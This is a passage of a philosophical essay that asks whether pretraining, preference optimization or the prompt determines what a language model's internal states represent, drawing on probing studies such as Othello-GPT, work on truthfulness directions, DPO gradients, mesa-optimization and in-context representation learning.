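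The word "ultimate" fits the argument a little awkwardly, because the network tracks the world as a means to predicting text. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, state the idea more directly. They take the function of a configuration of weights to be its role in reducing the loss, and suggest that representing the world may be an efficient means to that end. A network that has to predict the words of a physics textbook, for example, would do better with some internal grasp of physics. A means can have a function of its own, just as the heart's function is to pump blood even though pumping blood is only a means to survival.

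The main evidence comes from a small network called Othello-GPT. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so the legal moves depend on the whole position. Li and colleagues trained the network only on lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", and it learned to continue them with legal moves.

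They then trained probes, small separate classifiers that receive only the network's internal states, to classify each square as black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. Memorized games cannot explain this performance, because Othello has far too many possible positions. In one experiment, the researchers also picked one of the four possible opening moves and left every game that began with it out of the training data. The network played just as well in those games as in the others. Nanda and colleagues later found that the network encodes each square relative to the player about to move, as "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they changed a square from "yours" to "mine" inside the network, its predictions changed to match the altered board.

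The probes show that the states carry information about the board, and the interventions show that the network uses it. Neither directly shows why training kept the states. Coelho Mollo and Millière infer from these results that training preserved the states because they tracked the board, which made legal moves easier to predict and so lowered the loss. This inference is reasonable, because it is hard to see why else a network trained only on lists of moves would contain a model of a board.

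It is less clear that the board counts as part of the world. A list of moves determines the position, so in every training game, a state that tracks the board also tracks a summary of the text so far. Goldstein and Levinstein themselves say that the rules of Othello work like a grammar, permitting some moves and excluding others. Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that games are a special case, with explicit rules and a fixed set of pieces and squares. They expect the same kind of selection in ordinary text only in limited domains.

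The argument is strongest where a few facts shape many sentences, as the layout of a country shapes what people write about travelling in it. It is weakest for isolated facts, such as the year a bridge opened. No pattern predicts that year, so the network must store it whichever method it uses. If most pages misprint the year, the hidden cause that matters for prediction is the misprint rather than the bridge's actual opening.

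### How text alone can produce a truth code

Many language models have a truthfulness direction, a direction in their activation space that separates true statements from false ones. This is puzzling because the pretraining loss doesn't measure whether a statement is true. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation and tests it by observing such a direction form during training. This gives more direct evidence of how the direction arises than examining a finished network can.

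Some researchers suggest that in ordinary text, true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones. A page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. A network that represents the first claim as false will therefore predict the second one better.

To check that falsehoods cluster, they used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled every mention of an event. Of the mentions labelled with certainty, 2.1% were false. If these were scattered at random, two mentions from the same article would both be false about 0.044% of the time, but the actual figure was 0.09%. The check is weaker than it looks because such labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. The sentence "The bridge did not collapse" mentions an event that did not happen, but the sentence may be true.

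Their main experiment uses artificial data, in which each example has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute. "France's capital, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British" would be a true example. With probability $\rho$, both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A network that has memorized the correct attributes can compare the first one with its memory, work out whether the example is true, and adjust its prediction of the second. When there are many possible attributes, the resulting reduction in loss on the second attribute is

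$$\mathcal{L}_{\neg T} - \mathcal{L}_{T} = -\rho \log \rho - (1-\rho)\log(1-\rho)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{T}$ is the loss of a network that represents whether the example is true, and $\mathcal{L}_{\neg T}$ is the loss of one that does not. Representing truth reduces the loss most, by about 0.69, when half the examples are true, and by only about 0.056 when 99% are true.

Even this small benefit was enough for a truthfulness direction to form when Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer network on 512 subjects and 512 attributes, with $\rho = 0.99$. The network memorized the correct attributes within the first 1,000 batches. The truthfulness direction appeared abruptly, but only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the network stopped confidently predicting the correct second attribute in false examples.

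A simplified version of the network shows how this can work. After reading the first subject and attribute, the network adds the attribute it has stored for that subject and subtracts the one it has just read. If the two match, they cancel, leaving a shorter vector. The network then rescales every vector to the same length (normalization), which enlarges the remaining components of the short ones. This makes the prediction of the second attribute more confident after a true statement. It also makes the components that true and false cases share larger in the true cases, so a linear classifier can separate the true cases from the false ones.

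The researchers also varied the proportion of true examples. The truthfulness direction appeared later when the proportion was higher, but it still appeared when 99.9% of the examples were true. It never appeared when all of them were true. This is expected if training builds the direction because it helps with prediction, since it cannot help a network trained without false examples. But in the simplified version, where the researchers fixed how much the network attended to each token, true and false statements became separable even when all the training examples were true. Training could not have favoured this separation for detecting falsehoods, so it was a by-product. A truthfulness direction in a finished model therefore does not prove that training selected for one.

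Large models behave in a broadly similar way. Ravfogel and colleagues examined copies of the open model Pythia-6.9B saved at different points in its pretraining. They measured how often the model completed a fact correctly, and how well a probe could detect whether the preceding statements were true, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe score |
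|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.67 |
| 40,000 | 73% | 0.76 |
| 143,000 (end) | 88% | 0.83 |

The two figures rose together for much of the training, so the two phases were less distinct than in the small network. The researchers also found no signs that normalization produced the separation in Pythia. They present their mechanism as one possible route to a truthfulness direction, and the checkpoints fit the general hypothesis better than that mechanism.

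The artificial data defines the true attribute for a subject as the one that appears with it most often, and this definition is the most important detail for the question of content. A network that worked in exactly this way would represent 1921 as the true year for the bridge and 1912 as false, because its truthfulness direction would track agreement with most of the text.

A defender of the first version can reply that real errors differ from the random ones in the experiment. Perhaps the few pages that print 1912 come from careful writers who are also right about other things, while the pages that print 1921 contain many other mistakes. A network that tracked which statements appear alongside reliable ones could then group 1912 with true statements, even though it is rare. The hypothesis allows for this, but the experiment cannot test it, because its random errors have no common source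 and never make a false answer more frequent than the true one.

### Tracking text and nothing further

On the second version of the view, pretraining fixes what a network's states represent, but those states represent only facts about text. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, takes this position about pretrained models, holding that their features represent statistics about which words occur together.

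Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, illustrates the difference with a model that completes "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but the news hardly spreads, most people go on writing "Warsaw", and nobody retrains the model. The model's answer is now wrong if its task is to name the capital, but as good as before if its task is to give the most likely next word.

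Williams decides which task the model has by using Nicholas Shea's idea that an outcome counts as a success if outcomes of that kind helped to stabilize the behaviour in the past. By this standard, a frog that catches a bead instead of food has failed. Pretraining stabilized the answer "Warsaw" because it matched the next word in the text. The updates would have reinforced the most likely continuation even if it had been false. Williams concludes that a model with no further training has the task of producing probable text, and that "Warsaw" is still a success.

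Poland's capital and the frog's food have different places in the explanations of what the model and the frog do. Food comes after the snap and determines whether snapping benefits the frog. The capital comes before the text and can affect training only through it. One could object that people wrote "Warsaw" because it was the capital, so the full explanation of the model's behaviour leads back to the city. Even so, every update would have been the same if the capital had been different but the pages had not, and different pages would have changed the updates even with the same capital. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, similarly complains that a language model merely inherits its causal relation to the world. Teleosemantics became credible by explaining animals without language, which selection favoured for feeding and fleeing, and Cojocariu thinks it loses its explanatory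 force when applied to systems selected for adequate language.

Grindrod reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He imagines training a model on a sophisticated artificial language whose expressions refer to nothing. The model would plausibly still predict the next token well and write new text that followed the same patterns. It could not do this by tracking what the words refer to, because they refer to nothing, yet developers would have trained it with the same procedure they use on English.

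Grindrod's case shows that next-token prediction does not by itself give a model functions that involve the world, so we cannot infer from fluent prediction alone that a model's states represent the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept this, because their argument also depends on where the text comes from. Text in the artificial language would also have hidden causes, the rules that generated it, and a network might well come to track those. But the causes of English text include rivers, cities and people.

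### Which correspondence does the work?

Williams does not think the model's task settles the matter. A model whose only task is to produce probable text might still represent the world as an intermediate step. For example, to continue a text by someone who knows little geography, it might start from the real capitals and then shift its answer away from them.

Ravfogel and colleagues found something like this pattern in Meta's Llama-3-8B. The model gave the correct ending of a factual statement a probability about four and a half times lower when the statement followed two false sentences than when it followed two true ones. The researchers then pushed the model's internal states towards the "true" side of its truthfulness direction, and the correct ending tended to become more probable, even after false sentences. The model had evidently stored the correct ending but given it a lower probability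 because of the false context. For facts of this kind, though, the correct ending is probably also the most frequent one in the training text, so the result does not show whether the model was using correctness or frequency.

Williams proposes an experiment on relations between internal states, which may mirror relations outside the network. For example, Merullo and colleagues found that a language model turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" by adding a particular vector to its internal state. Adding the same vector to the state for China produced "Beijing", although the intervention had no effect in 37% of cases. The model evidently relies on a regular relation between its states for countries and for cities. That relation might mirror the one between countries and their capitals, or the way the words occur together in text.

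Real-world relations sometimes differ from patterns of word co-occurrence. "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with the name of its capital, "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with the name of its capital, "Abuja". An experimenter could adjust the geometry of a layer in two ways, once so that Australia is related to Canberra as Poland is to Warsaw, and once so that Australia is related to Sydney in that way. If the first adjustment improves the model's performance more than the second, the model was relying on the match with the real world. For a model that has only been through pretraining, better performance means assigning higher probabilities to the words that come next in a text, whether or not the text is true.

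The result would depend on which textual pattern the experimenter chose as the rival. Counting how often two words occur together is a crude measure. A better one would count what follows "the capital of Australia is". Most pages presumably continue with "Canberra", so a model that tracked this pattern would look like one that tracked the world. To distinguish the two, the experimenter would need facts that most texts get wrong, such as the opening year of the misprinted bridge.

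A study by Chen and colleagues (2023) comes close to the proposed test. They trained probes to read a city's latitude and longitude from the internal states of two pretrained models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They then pushed those states towards or away from values matching the city's real position and asked the models which country the city was in. Pushing the states away from that position made the answers much worse, while pushing them towards it helped only slightly, perhaps because the models were already doing about as well as they could.

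Williams gives two reasons why this does not settle the question. Chen and colleagues counted an answer as successful if it was true, but neither model had been trained on human feedback, so the appropriate measure was how probable the answer was as a continuation. They also altered only the match with real geography. Cities that are close together may appear in similar texts, so damaging the map could also have damaged a pattern of words. The experiment would have to alter the two separately and compare the effects.

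## The view that fine-tuning and preference optimization fix content

During pretraining, no update makes an answer less probable because it is false. Preference optimization uses raters who can check answers against the facts. When a rater looks up the year a bridge opened and rejects the misprinted "1921", training makes that answer less probable, partly because it is false. Some philosophers therefore think post-training is the first stage that clearly gives a network's states the function of tracking the world.

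### Ranking answers by accuracy

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue for this view with an idealized example. Developers start with a model that has gone through pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. It follows instructions reasonably well but has not been trained specifically to be accurate. Judges compare pairs of responses and pick the one with more truth and fewer falsehoods, ignoring everything else, including style. The developers then train the model on these choices with DPO.

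Direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the chosen responses, which strengthens internal states that help the model produce accurate responses. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, those states help because they carry information about the relevant facts. Training therefore selected them for carrying that information, and a state that doesn't match the facts fails to perform its function.

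Not every strengthened state may be of this kind. A state could also reduce falsehoods by making the model more cautious, for instance by making it say that it doesn't know when the bridge opened. Training might select such a state because it tracks how reliable the model's memory is, which is a fact about the model and not about bridges. The judges in the example reward truths as well as penalizing falsehoods, so training would favor caution only sometimes.

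Williams reaches a similar conclusion by applying Shea's standard of success, which depends on what stabilized a behaviour. Shea counts learning from feedback as a stabilizing process, along with natural selection and whatever helps an individual to survive. Raters apply standards such as helpfulness and honesty, which require them to consider what an answer means. Williams infers that feedback selects against bad answers "in virtue of their semantic inappropriateness". If Poland moved its capital to Kraków, a model trained this way would therefore fail at its task if it kept answering "Warsaw".

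Semantic appropriateness includes coherence and consistency as well as truth. Williams claims only that a model as a whole *can* acquire the task of giving true answers through training on feedback. This is a further reason to expect internal states whose function is to match the world. To find such states, researchers would still need to run the experiment Williams proposes, but with truth as the measure of success.

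Post-training is much shorter than pretraining, but this does not affect either argument. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained network whose random starting weights happen to match those of a fully trained model. They hold that its states represent nothing at first, but that even brief fine-tuning would begin to give them functions.

### Demonstrations and comparisons

Coelho Mollo and Millière base their argument on preference optimization because supervised fine-tuning only shows a model what to do. The loss functions make the difference precise. In its last step, the network gives each token $v$ a score $z_v$ and converts the scores into probabilities $p_v$. If the demonstration continues with the token $y$, the loss at that position pushes each score by an amount proportional to

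$$-\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}}{\partial z_v} = \begin{cases} 1 - p_v & \text{if } v = y \\ -p_v & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose that after "The bridge opened in", the network gives "1921" a probability of 0.7, "the" a probability of 0.2 and "1912" a probability of 0.1. If the demonstration continues with "1912", the pushes on their scores are −0.7, −0.2 and +0.9. The update lowers the score of "1921", which is false, but also of "the", which might have begun "the year 1912". The size of each penalty depends only on the probability the network gave the token. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore give a state the function of matching what a demonstrator writes. A well-informed demonstrator will usually write the truth, but reliable web pages in the pretraining data are usually true too.

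In DPO, every update depends on a contrast between two answers. For a single comparison, it moves the weights in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta_\theta(x,y_l) - \Delta_\theta(x,y_w)]\big)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

Here $\nabla_\theta$ stands for the change in the weights that most rapidly increases the quantity after it. The update therefore raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. If the judges always prefer "1912" to "1921", these updates add up. Judges who care only about accuracy have no reason to prefer "1912" to "the year 1912". If they choose between those two at random, the updates favoring each phrasing cancel on average at the start of training, while the updates favoring true answers over false ones accumulate.

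DPO supplies only the contrast, however. If the judges always picked the longer answer, the same algorithm would select for length.

### Butlin's proposal about shared concepts

In *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines* (2021), Patrick Butlin argued that chatbots could acquire concepts of the world from people. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, explains that this proposal relies on social externalism, the view that what a person's concepts refer to depends partly on other people. In Hilary Putnam's example, someone who cannot tell elms from beeches still means elms by "elm" because other people can tell them apart. Butlin thinks chatbots could share human concepts in this way because they depend so heavily on what people tell them.

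Søgaard lists three conditions from Butlin's account. The system must defer to experts, so if it learns that experts do not count certain trees as elms, it must be disposed to stop representing them as elms. It must treat separate uses of a word as referring to the same thing. And its states must covary with what they represent. Søgaard replies that a model that has only been pretrained seems to meet all three, because the people who wrote its training text can serve as the experts.

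If Søgaard is right, deference does not explain why post-training should matter more than pretraining. But the argument from accuracy rankings offers an explanation, because nothing in pretraining compares two answers and favours the truer one.

### Tracking the world or tracking what raters believe

A judge who ranks answers by accuracy has to rely on her beliefs about the world. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* concludes that fine-tuning redirects a model's representations towards human beliefs, as people express them in text and in their annotations of the model's outputs. On this rival reading, post-training changes what a network's states represent, but they still don't represent the world. The paper argues that a system can be competent in dealing with the world without representing it, at least when that competence is understanding.

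The argument that pretraining does not give a network the function of tracking the world also supports the rival reading, with the raters' beliefs in place of the pages. If the bridge had opened in a different year but the raters had believed the same things, every update would have been the same. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) similarly holds that language models have access to truths about the world only through the people who provide training data and feedback, who can easily distort those truths.

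Ruyant reaches a related conclusion in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, drawing on philosophers' work on how scientific models represent. He argues that a language model represents a class of appropriate language that its makers have constructed. But his claim is about the model as a whole, so it doesn't settle what the model's internal states have the function of tracking.

A defender of the world-tracking reading can point out that animals also learn through intermediaries. A rat learns to press a lever for sugar water because the sweet taste sets off a reward signal in its brain that strengthens the habit. Saccharin has no calories but can also set off the signal, and if it replaced the sugar without changing the signal, the rat would learn the same habit. If an intermediary always took over the content, an animal's learned states would represent only its own reward signals.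 Teleosemanticists who appeal to learning want to say that such states can represent food. They can justify this by pointing out that rats like sweetness because sweet things nourished their ancestors.

Approval could play the same role in preference optimization. In the idealized example, the developers set accuracy as the standard, and conscientious judges would look at evidence before choosing. Pretraining has no such standard or judges, and it rewards matching a joke or a novel just as it rewards matching an encyclopedia.

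This defence works only where approval varies with the truth, and whether real raters' approval does is an empirical question. The belief reading is least plausible where a program tests code the model has written by running it, because then nobody's opinion decides the reward.

### Whose contact with the world?

Cojocariu would reject the comparison with the rat, because the rat's liking for sugar is its own. He accepts that training is a form of selection but asks what it selects for. A frog whose detector misfires goes hungry, so the animal that has the representation also suffers from the error. In preference optimization, the model has the internal states, but the standard comes from the raters, who have lived in the world and learned about it. The model receives only a signal that makes similar text more or less probable. "The grounding lives in the rater," he writes. In his view, teleosemantics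 always presupposed that an organism was in contact with its surroundings, and nobody had to state this condition because every animal meets it.

This objection combines two complaints that are best answered separately. Teleosemantics already allows for one of them, that the standard belongs to someone else. On Papineau's account of vervet monkeys, the listeners' needs set the standard for a signal that another monkey produces.

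Trained animals are a closer parallel. Suppose a trainer knows which suitcase contains explosives and rewards a dog for sitting next to it. The dog has no use for explosives, and if someone had misinformed the trainer, the trainer would reward the dog for sitting next to the wrong suitcase. Yet it seems natural to say that the dog's response indicates explosives, and that the dog makes a mistake when it sits next to a suitcase full of soap.

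Cojocariu also objects that a model trained only on text cannot perceive what it responds to, as the monkey and the dog can. When the fly leaves, the frog's signal stops, but a change in the world has no effect on a trained model's states until someone writes about it and the model receives the text. He imagines settlers who take a model trained on Earth to Mars. They soon come to use "outside" to mean a lethal vacuum, but the model still suggests stepping outside for fresh air.

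Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that people also acquire many concepts from testimony alone. They distinguish how a state gets its content from whether it has content of its own. A state may get its content from other people and still have it when nobody is interpreting it. The Mars case does not refute this. Someone who left for Mars before Poland moved its capital, and who heard no news from Earth, would keep believing that the capital was Warsaw, and that outdated belief would still be about Poland.

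Cojocariu could answer that this person had experience of places before learning the names of any capitals. He holds that language can refer to the world only because speakers have already encountered it, as a child knows dogs before learning the word "dog". This claim goes beyond standard teleosemantics, and the testimony reply does not answer it. But if the claim is true, training on text cannot give a model states that represent the world, whether in pretraining or post-training, so the claim gives no reason to prefer one stage to the other.

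### States that already existed before post-training

The argument from post-training applies most directly to states that post-training forms or alters. If preference optimization builds a new state that distinguishes true dates from false ones, or adjusts an old state to do so, the raters' comparisons help explain why that state exists or why it changed. But pretraining may also have built states that post-training leaves unchanged, and on this argument those states gain no new function.

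Coelho Mollo and Millière's case of the two identical networks shows that they think post-training adds content to whatever pretraining can provide, without necessarily replacing any of it.

To show that post-training changes what an earlier state represents, a defender must assume that new selection displaces old. A modern-history theory can justify this assumption only for states that recent updates have maintained because of a new effect, and only if the relevant part of pretraining no longer counts as recent for those states. If all past selection counts, the state has both functions, and the argument from post-training does not establish which one determines its content.

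Søgaard raises a problem for the view that only fine-tuned models can refer to the world. Suppose a pretrained model is already so good that fine-tuning changes none of its weights. On this view, the fine-tuned version refers to the world and the original does not, although the two are identical. If people downloaded copies of both, some copies would understand language and others would not, which Søgaard finds absurd.

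A defender can reply that if no weights changed, there was no selection in post-training, so neither version gained anything from it. Unchanged weights are also less likely under DPO than they sound. At the start of training, $\Delta_\theta$ is zero for both answers, whatever their probabilities, so the factor in front of the contrast equals $\beta/2$ even if the model already answers "1912" 99% of the time. The update still strengthens whatever produces that preference, which may include states from pretraining. In reinforcement learning with a reward model, by contrast, if the model gives the same answer every time, there is no other answer to compare it with, so the reward produces no update.

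Søgaard also imagines two companies that fine-tune copies of the same model, one to make it less sexist and the other to make it socialist, and happen to end up with identical weights. A historical theory allows the two models' states to differ in content. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept such results. Anyone who cannot accept them has a reason to reject historical theories in general, including those that favour pretraining.

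### What the model's "1931" would mean

In the bridge example, suppose the preference optimization that favours "1931" also adjusts R, the state that drives the answer. On the belief reading, R now represents the year the raters believe the bridge opened, so the value that produces "1931" is accurate and the one that produces "1912" is not. This reading must specify when the raters hold the belief. If they all learn the true date a week after training ends, either R becomes inaccurate or it represents what they believed during training.

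On the world-tracking reading, R represents the year the bridge opened, and "1931" is false. The comparisons about this one bridge cannot support that reading, because the raters rejected the true answer, so its defender has to consider other bridges as well. If R belongs to a mechanism that handles opening years in general, and the raters are right about 95% of bridges, then agreement with the actual years helps to explain most of the updates that favoured the mechanism. In the same way, the frog's signal can represent food even though frogs sometimes snap at beads.

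However, a bead does not feed the frog, whereas a false answer that the raters believe earns the same reward as a true one. The raters' beliefs explain all 100 outcomes, while the truth explains only 95. If R's end is reward, the condition that ensures success is that the raters believe the answer, so the belief reading follows from Papineau's formula. To avoid that conclusion, a defender has to say that the end is accuracy, because the developers and raters were trying to select for it. The argument then needs the premise that people's intentions can help to set the functions of a network's states, as they do for artifacts on Griffiths's account.

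If the judges look up the year, as conscientious judges in Coelho Mollo and Millière's example would, they choose "1912", which is accurate on one reading because the bridge opened that year and on the other because the judges believe it did. Williams's experiment could not decide between the two readings, because to run it on a model trained on feedback, the experimenter would first have to decide whether a successful answer is one that is true or one that the judges would approve.

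## The view that the current context can fix content

Defenders of pretraining and of post-training both trace a state's function to weight updates that ended before the user typed anything. But what counts as a good answer often depends on the prompt. Someone who pastes in the story about the bridge and asks when it opened probably wants the story's date, 1941, so the true year, 1912, would be a mistake. If a state's content is the condition under which it helps the model with its task, and the prompt sets the task, then the prompt should help fix the content.

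A prompt can also set a task that nobody trained the model for. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite an experiment by Patel and Pavlick. The prompts paired a few colour words with amounts of red, green and blue (0, 100 and 100 for cyan), and the model had to supply the amounts for other colour words. The right answer depends on what the colour is like. A defender of the context view can say that the model's states represent colours while it does this task, whatever they represented before.

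The difficulty is that functions need a history, and a prompt changes no weights. One response is that the network learns briefly as it processes the prompt. Another is that its states inherit functions from the mechanism that produces them.

### Learning while reading

Coelho Mollo and Millière describe pretraining as meta-learning, or learning to learn. The training text contains many implicit tasks, such as completing a sentence grammatically, recalling a fact or solving a problem, so training favours networks that can pick up a new task quickly. Training is the outer loop, which adjusts the weights, and the inner loop is the forward pass, the computation that turns a prompt into a prediction. They suggest that the model infers the task from examples in the prompt, constructs an internal objective for it, and selects patterns of activation that serve the objective. If the task is about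 colours, those patterns would acquire a function that involves colours.

They base this suggestion on *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), in which von Oswald and colleagues propose that next-token training installs a learning algorithm inside the forward pass. As the network reads a sequence, it builds a small model of that sequence, with its own parameters $\Phi$. It improves $\Phi$ by following the gradient of a loss $L_t(e_{1:t}, \Phi)$, which measures how well the small model fits the tokens $e_{1:t}$ read so far. On this hypothesis, ordinary training produces the inner learner without anyone designing it.

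A simple case shows how a network could learn without changing its weights. Suppose the prompt contains pairs of numbers $(x_i, y_i)$, and the network has to predict $y$ for a new $x$. The small model is $y = \Phi x$, and $\Phi$ starts at zero. One step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ gives

$$L(\Phi) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (y_i - \Phi x_i)^2, \qquad \Phi_1 = 0 - \eta\,\frac{dL}{d\Phi}\Big|_{\Phi=0} = \eta \sum_i x_i y_i$$

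If the pairs are (1, 2) and (2, 4) and $\eta$ is 0.2, then $\Phi_1$ is 2. The small model has learned to double its input, so its prediction for 3 is 6. The prediction can also be written as $\eta\sum_i (x_i x)\,y_i$, a weighted sum of the earlier answers. Networks of this kind combine information from earlier tokens through an operation called attention, and a simplified form of attention can compute such sums directly.

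*On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that training can produce this behaviour in a one-layer network with simplified attention. The trained network carries out one step of gradient descent on a least-squares problem like the one above if the starting points of the training sequences meet a certain condition. It recovers the process that generated the sequences only under a stronger condition. The proof makes the hypothesis credible but does not establish it for large models such as chatbots, which are far more complicated.

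### Does a conversation select anything?

A selected-effect function depends on what happened before a state existed, which weakens the objection that the network keeps nothing from a conversation after it ends. For example, an infant's habit of crying for its father has a function even on the last day the infant has the habit.

The more serious problem is the requirement that the state exist because of what earlier states like it did. In the doubling example, the network computes a weighted sum without first trying $\Phi = 0$, failing and correcting itself. We can describe this sum as a step of learning or simply as an average of earlier answers, and on the second description nothing has succeeded or failed. A forward pass also doesn't produce several patterns and keep the best one, although Coelho Mollo and Millière write of selecting activation patterns.

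Garson's theory requires only differential retention among items that draw on a common resource. Attention normally does not affect which states are retained. It looks like a common resource, because each attention operation divides a fixed total among the earlier tokens, but the states for those tokens stay in memory unchanged whether or not later tokens attend to them. If an engineer saved memory by deleting the states that received the least attention, the remaining ones would be there partly because of what they contributed, and Garson's definition might apply.

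A conversation with corrections is a better candidate. Suppose the model answers "1912", and the user replies that she meant the year in the story. The model then answers "1941", and she thanks it and asks ten more questions. The exchange stays in the prompt, so the model keeps answering from the story partly because she approved of an answer of that kind. This is close to trial-and-error learning, and the states that produce such answers could gain a short-lived function from it. But if she had specified the story at the start, the model would have answered from it straight away. Most in-context adaptation similarly involves no trial and error, so selection within the conversation can't be the general explanation.

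### Functions inherited from a mechanism

Millikan's theory does not require selection among the new states themselves. The definition in Millikan's 1989 paper has a second clause for items that are not copies of anything. Roughly, an item has the function F if an earlier device produced it, that device had F as a function in the circumstances, and the device normally gets F done by producing items of this kind. Millikan calls F a derived proper function of the item.

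Millikan (2002), in *Biofunctions*, explains the idea with a chameleon. Selection favoured the mechanism that changes the chameleon's skin because it made the skin match whatever was underneath. Producing this match is a relational function. When the chameleon sits on something brown, the mechanism has the "adapted" function of turning the skin brown, and it loses that function when the chameleon moves to a green leaf. Similarly, young sea otters learn what to eat from their mothers. If a mother eats sea urchins, the learning mechanism puts her pup into a state whose derived function is to make it collect and eat sea urchins. A pup whose mother eats abalone acquires a state with a different function.

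Honeybees show how a new state can have content. A bee that has found nectar tells other bees which way to fly by the angle of its dance. That exact dance may be new, since bees may never have found nectar in that direction before. It still has the function of sending bees that way, because selection favoured the general relation between dances and directions.

A state that arises in response to a prompt could get its function in the same way. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, emphasizes that an item can have a derived function without having been selected, whereas Garson's theory requires the item itself to have gone through several rounds of selection. Roloff uses derived functions to answer an old objection to teleosemantics, that it cannot explain thoughts about things too recent to have mattered in evolution, such as microwave ovens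 or democracy. If people have a mechanism for forming concepts of whatever they encounter, someone who hears about democracy for the first time can form a concept with the new function of storing information about it.

Garson finds this solution inelegant because the theory first denies functions to things that are not reproduced and then gives them lesser ones. Roloff replies that a derived function is only a redescription of a relational function together with particular circumstances, so anyone who accepts relational functions already accepts derived ones. Millikan likewise cautions that derived functions can look new when they are "just fragments torn from the same old relational functions operating in new contexts".

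This defence also implies that the prompt alone can't fix what a state represents. The branch makes brown the right colour for the chameleon, but selection made matching the standard. In the bridge example, the story supplies the year 1941, and training determines how R, the state that drives the answer, is supposed to relate to the story. If training selected the mechanism for predicting how the present text continues, the value of R that produces "1941" represents what the text will say, and it is accurate. If training selected the mechanism for finding out when things happened, with the prompt as evidence, the same value represents the year the bridge opened, and it is inaccurate because the mechanism has treated fiction as evidence.

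Whether a network has a relational function also depends on how its mechanism works. Millikan compares relational functions to an adding machine, which does the same thing every time because it always produces the sum of its inputs. She adds that if the machine looked up each answer in an enormous chart, it would not be using a general principle to get each sum right. A network that had stored a response for each kind of prompt would therefore lack the relational function that the argument needs.

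Manipulative prompts raise a further difficulty. Millikan allows an item to have a derived function even if its production only approximates the normal process, since otherwise there could be no false beliefs. Roloff applies this to addictive drugs, which cause a release of dopamine without the experience of reward that would normally cause it, and argues that the connections they strengthen in the brain still have derived functions. By the same reasoning, a state that a user has tricked a model into could still have its usual kind of content but be inaccurate. But Millikan doesn't define how close the approximation must be, so her theory can't be used to determine how strange a prompt can be before the states it produces have no function.

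### Words as places on a map

Park, Lee and colleagues, in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025), found that a prompt can reorganize a model's states for words. They used words to label the points of a graph, in which some points are linked, and showed models the sequence of words passed on a random walk along the links. In such a walk, "apple" might come before "sock" only because the two words label neighbouring points. Once the prompt was long enough, the models' states for the words shifted suddenly from a structure based on their ordinary meanings to one based on the graph. Park and colleagues hypothesize that the model makes this shift by minimizing a quantity analogous to energy.

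If training selected a mechanism for capturing whatever structure lies behind a text, the state for "apple" now has the derived function of marking a place on the graph. But a cruder mechanism could also predict the next word by copying whatever followed "apple" earlier in the prompt. If training selected that mechanism instead, the state's derived function would concern the earlier text, not the graph.

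Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, tried to separate inferring a graph's structure from copying its transitions by mixing walks from two different graphs. At intermediate mixtures, the model's states encoded both graphs, in directions at right angles, which is hard to explain if the model only copies. Transplanting late-layer states from one run of the model into another carried over almost all of the first run's preference for one graph. Pushing the states along the difference between the graphs moved the predictions in the intended direction, whereas control pushes of matched size, or ones computed from shuffled labels, did not. They conclude that the model infers the structure and copies transitions in parallel. A single prompt may therefore give a word's state two derived functions, and a theory of content would need a way to choose between them.

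### A factuality direction that reverses

It is harder to say whether a prompt can change how a model represents truth. Lampinen, Li and colleagues studied this in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), mainly using Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model that has been through post-training. They wrote yes/no questions about generic facts, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, and gave the model each question twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No". They recorded the model's internal states as it processed the answer and trained a classifier on them to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. This gave them a truthfulness direction, which they call a factuality direction.

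To measure how well this direction separates the answers in a given context, they use a margin score:

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^{+}) - \phi(q_i, a_i^{-})\big]$$

Here $a_i^{+}$ is the correct answer to question $q_i$, $a_i^{-}$ is the incorrect one, and $\phi$ is the classifier's score for an answer. A question adds 5 to the margin if the correct answer scores 3 and the incorrect one scores −2, and subtracts 5 if the scores are swapped. A negative total means the incorrect answers lie further towards the "factual" side.

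A short prompt made the margin negative. The user announced that it was "opposite day" and asked for the opposite of every real answer. Two examples followed, one of which placed the Fortune 500 companies in Antarctica. Incorrect answers to new questions about science then scored as more factual than correct ones. A direction for ethical answers reversed in the same way. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the first direction had always tracked the answer the model was expected to give, rather than factuality. The two coincide in an ordinary context because post-training encourages factual answers. They fitted a new direction on generic questions asked both with and without the opposite-day prompt, so that it had to pick out the correct answer in both cases.

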